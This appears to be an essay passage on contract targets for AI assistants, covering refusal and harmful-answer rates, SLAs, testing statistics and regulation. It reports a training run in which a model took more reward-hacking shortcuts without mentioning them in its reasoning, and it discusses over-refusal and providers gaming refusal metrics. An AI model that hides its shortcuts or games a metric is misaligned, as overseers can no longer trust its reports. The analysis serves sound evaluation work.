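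The budget needs to be divided, however, or all 10,000 refusals could fall on one toxicology department. Google makes a similar point about speed. If 90% of requests take a tenth of a second and the rest take ten seconds, many users will be unhappy, so it suggests adding a second, looser limit that covers 99% of requests. A customer could likewise limit the delay after a wrongful refusal, for example by requiring that 90% of affected users get help within ten minutes and 99% within a day.

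Error budgets are a poor fit for grave harms. A provider with unused budget may take more risk, but nobody should tell a provider that its budget allows one more serious injury. A budget also resets each month, which makes sense for minutes of downtime but not for injuries. And severe incidents are too rare for a monthly count to guide decisions.

Every severe incident should trigger the same steps, such as notice within a day, an investigation and a deadline for the fix. This is better than demanding zero incidents and fining the provider for each one, because a provider could guarantee zero only by refusing almost every request, and fines would discourage it from looking for incidents. Minor harmful answers, such as crude jokes, are numerous and mild enough to have their own error budget.

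### What AI providers promise now

Published service terms cover whether the system responds and sometimes how fast. For AI models on its Azure cloud, Microsoft (2025) offers a credit of 10% of the fee if uptime falls below 99.9% and 25% if it falls below 99%. A call fails if it returns an error code. A refusal arrives as an ordinary reply, so it counts as a success. If the service wrongly refuses 2% of a million benign requests, 20,000 requests go unanswered, twenty times as many as a 99.9% target for answered calls would allow, and the customer gets no credit for them.

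Microsoft calculates the error rate for each minute and averages it over all the minutes in the period, counting minutes without requests as free of errors, so idle time lowers the rate. Suppose a firm uses the service for eight hours on each of 22 working days, and 2% of its calls fail. Averaged over a 30-day month, its error rate is about 0.5%. The firm gets a 10% credit, but it would get 25% if the rate were based on its calls alone.

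For customers who reserve capacity, Microsoft also makes a promise about speed, measured in tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If performance is poor, the customer's only remedy is credits, which it must claim with evidence. Credits can't exceed the monthly fee for the service, however much the failure cost the customer.

OpenAI's paid options follow the same pattern. *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% uptime for every model. It also lists speed commitments for GPT-5.6 and earlier models, such as more than 80 tokens per second 99% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none for the newer GPT-6 family. OpenAI offers similar terms to customers who buy capacity in advance. None of the listed commitments covers refusals or harmful answers.

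Anthropic promises less. According to its *Service tiers*, the standard tier offers "best-effort availability", with no uptime figure. Existing customers can still use a priority tier that targets 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it doesn't cover recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's own status data, which showed uptime of about 99.05% for its developer service over 90 days. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, compared with the just over two hours that a 99.9% target would have allowed.

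Customers may also struggle to check a promise that sounds precise. In the user forum thread *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, one contributor explains that OpenAI averages speed over five-minute intervals, but that OpenAI doesn't describe the method fully enough for a customer to reproduce it. Averaging could also hide some slow replies. If a provider and a customer can disagree about tokens per second, they will disagree far more about whether an answer was harmful.

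These are standard terms. A government or large company may privately negotiate stricter ones, and safety promises may appear in documents other than service agreements.

### A precedent in email filtering

The same Microsoft agreement sets targets for two kinds of error in a different product, its email filters, which can let spam through or block legitimate mail. Microsoft offers credits for both. An AI system can make similar errors by answering harmful requests or refusing benign ones.

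| Failure | When a credit is due | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed spam | The filter catches less than 99% of spam on more than a quarter of days | 25%, rising to 100% |
| Legitimate mail blocked as spam | More than 1 in 250,000 emails | 25%, rising to 100% |
| Infection by a known virus | Any infection in the month | 25% |

The limit on blocked mail is much tighter than the limit on spam, presumably because a lost contract matters more than an unwanted advertisement. A customer for an AI system would also want unequal limits, but for dangerous subjects the tighter one would be on letting something through.

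The virus target allows no failures. A single infection earns the credit, although a second one in the same month adds nothing. The promise covers only known viruses, those that widely used commercial scanners can detect. This is a sensible way to share responsibility for a threat that attackers keep changing, and it would work for AI too. A provider can promise to block a published method of disguising harmful requests within a few days, though it can't promise to stop every method that anyone will ever invent.

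The small print also shows how an AI contract could go wrong. Mail that lands in the junk folder doesn't count as wrongly blocked, so the filter can be cautious without hurting its score. Similarly, if an AI contract counted only outright refusals, a provider could pass doubtful requests to a weaker model without hurting its score. The false-positive ratio is a share of all email, including spam. If half of all mail is legitimate, a limit of 1 in 250,000 emails allows the filter to wrongly block 1 in 125,000 legitimate messages. Customers must also accept that classification is subjective and that Microsoft, the supplier, will estimate both rates in good faith from evidence the customers provide.

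### How many prompts a low rate takes

Suppose a provider promises that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests will get a harmful answer. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Supporting a claim that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful prompts takes about 30,000 such prompts without a failure. One failure raises the number of prompts needed by more than half.

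| Rate to rule out | Prompts needed with no failures | Prompts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

Public test sets are much smaller. A system that passed all 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024 could still fail on up to about 1 in 1,900 prompts.

A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 prompts without a failure. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. Using 47,000 prompts and allowing one failure raises the 74% to about 92% without weakening the standard of proof. Test designers should choose the number of prompts and allowed failures before testing starts, because afterwards the provider will have a reason to favor whichever version its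 system passed.

The formula assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies will produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 replies, which people could review in a day. A judge that misses half of the harmful replies is worse, because a clean result supports an upper limit of only 1 in 5,000 on the harmful rate, and the results don't show that the judge is missing any.

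Independence is just as important. A team can easily make 30,000 prompts by writing 300 and having a language model reword each one a hundred times. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test contains only 300 independent trials and can't support a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 100. In practice, the effective number of independent trials will be between 300 and 30,000, depending on how much the wording affects the outcome.

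Over-refusal is far easier to measure because the limits are looser and benign requests are plentiful. A random sample of 10,000 benign requests measures a rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Someone would have to sort through about 3 million live requests to collect 30,000 harmful ones if 1% of traffic is harmful.

### Users who look for weak points

Even a perfect result on a test of 30,000 prompts supports a claim only about requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Someone who wants dangerous help tries different requests, notices what almost works and builds on it, so their requests target the system's weakest points rather than being a random sample.

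Suppose one phrasing in a million defeats the safeguards. A test of 30,000 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including one. Then somebody finds such a phrasing and posts it online. If the system receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and 1,000 of them now use that phrasing, the harmful compliance rate in live use rises from almost zero to 10%, even though the test was done correctly and the system hasn't changed.

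Testing more random prompts is an inefficient way to find attacks that work repeatedly. A customer could hire skilled attackers for a fixed number of hours and record whether they find one. This is closer to the real threat, but the result has no neat upper bound because it depends on the attackers. A team that finds nothing in 200 hours may have been unlucky or unimaginative. AI agents can now do some of the searching for much less money than a human team.

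The time to correct a fault matters here for the same reason that the length of a shortage matters at an air base:

harmful answers from one weakness = uses per day × days until the fix

A weakness that people exploit 1,000 times a month produces 1,000 harmful answers if it stays open for 30 days and 100 if the provider closes it in three. The provider largely controls how long a weakness stays open after somebody finds it, but not when somebody finds it.

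### When the number improves and the behaviour doesn't

AI training provides a recent example of a misleading measure. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, but models sometimes earn the reward through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without making it work as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can often catch a shortcut by reading that reasoning.

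*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

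If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs.

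Google's training run rewarded whatever lowered the penalty, although nobody was trying to raise a score. A provider whose contract makes it lose money for each refusal puts similar pressure on its models, which could respond with vague answers that contain no recognisable refusal. A customer can protect itself by keeping at least one measure out of the contract, such as a survey of whether staff got the help they needed. If the measure tied to payment improves and the survey results don't, the customer should look at the replies.

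### Developer, deployer and user

An AI service usually involves at least three parties. The developer trains the model, builds the filters, sets how strict they are, and decides when to replace the model with a new version. The deployer, such as a bank that builds an assistant on the model, writes the assistant's standing instructions, decides who can sign in, connects it to documents and other software, and often keeps the logs. The user writes the requests, may lie about their purpose, and decides what to do with the answers.

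Each party can worsen a measure that affects another party's pay. If a bank tells its assistant never to discuss tax, the assistant will refuse many harmless questions, and the developer shouldn't be penalised for those refusals. One way to divide the responsibility is to run the same harmless prompts with and without the bank's instructions. If the model refuses 0.8% without them and 4% with them, about 3.2 percentage points of the refusal rate come from the bank's choices. This split is imperfect, since a better model might have interpreted the same instructions more sensibly.

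Lists of exceptions need to be written carefully, as the F-35's adjusted readiness rates showed. Microsoft's agreement excludes problems caused by customers breaking its acceptable-use policies. That is reasonable for uptime, but an AI contract that applied the same exclusion to harmful answers could remove nearly all of them from the count and leave the measure with almost no denominator, because most harmful requests break those policies.

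Knowledge of severe incidents, like control, is divided between the developer and its customers, so each needs a duty to tell the other what it knows. A hospital is likely to learn that a patient has been hurt long before the developer does, while the developer may notice that the same attack is working against many customers at once.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both regulate the developers of the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to show that they comply, and replaces "undue delay" with deadlines. A company that signs it has two days to first report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity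 breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, but must publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

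Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a maximum rate of harmful answers or wrongful refusals. Their numerical thresholds determine which developers must comply, how serious an event has to be and how soon a company must report it. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so most of the harm that would worry a hospital or a bank falls far below the threshold. The AI Act comes closest to setting a rate in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. Providers must declare how accurate these systems are, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without specifying a figure.

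A customer can take a definition of a serious incident and a timetable for reporting one from these laws, but it will have to negotiate the error rates itself.

### An illustrative set of targets

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI assistant for its staff, who will send it about a million requests a month. The targets below only illustrate how several targets could work together, and the numbers would need to change with the setting.

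| Measure | Illustrative target | Who checks it | If the provider misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% of calls answered in each 30 days | Hospitals, from their own logs | Fee credit |
| Over-refusal rate | At most 1% overall and 3% in any department | Hospital staff, from a monthly sample | Fee credit and a plan to fix it |
| Delay after a wrongful refusal | 90% of users helped within 10 minutes, 99% within a day | Hospitals, by following up a sample | Fee credit |
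| Harmful compliance rate, grave subjects | Below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, for every new version | Independent tester, with unpublished prompts | Hospitals keep the old version |
| Time to correct a fault | Reported weakness closed within 3 days, without exceeding the refusal limits | Independent tester, by retest | Fee credit, then a right to suspend the service |
| Severe incidents | No allowance; notice within 24 hours and a joint investigation | Both sides | Penalty for late notice or concealment, not for the incident itself |

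The refusal limits stop the provider from meeting the harm target by blocking everything or one department's work. The provider would be penalized over a severe incident only for failing to report it, although the hospitals would keep any rights they have to compensation. Six measures is already one more than the maximum Google recommends for a service.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is arbitrary, and a provider could object to it. The hospitals would have to defend it by estimating how many harmful answers it allows and how bad each could be. The usual alternative is to start from what the provider already achieves. Google's guide does this for a first target, rounding a measured 97.123% down to 97%, but it warns against letting current performance limit later targets. A customer with little bargaining power may never get a target beyond current performance, as the F-35 programme found when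 it agreed to pay for readiness far below what the services needed.

Testing is also expensive, because every new version needs a tester whom both sides trust and tens of thousands of fresh prompts on serious subjects, each different enough to count as a separate trial. Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. If each test takes a month, the hospitals will always be using an older model, which may have weaknesses that the new one no longer has. One hospital group probably couldn't afford this testing alone, but many customers could share a single test.

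Checking refusals also means somebody has to read what doctors and nurses typed, some of which will concern patients. The hospitals could remove names or ask staff for permission, but either step makes the sample less complete. If staff can opt out, they will probably withhold the most sensitive requests, which are also the ones a filter is most likely to refuse.

The most serious objection is that the person harmed may not be a party to the contract. If the assistant helps someone plan a poisoning, the victim will have had no say in the limit of 1 in 10,000. The hospitals notice every wrongful refusal but may never hear about a harmful answer, so when the provider asks for a looser harm target in return for fewer refusals, both sides have a reason to agree. An air force that negotiates over grounded aircraft at least suffers the consequences itself when it sets the target too low. Someone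 other than the two parties would have to set a minimum standard for harm to outsiders, and EU and California laws don't yet set one as a rate.
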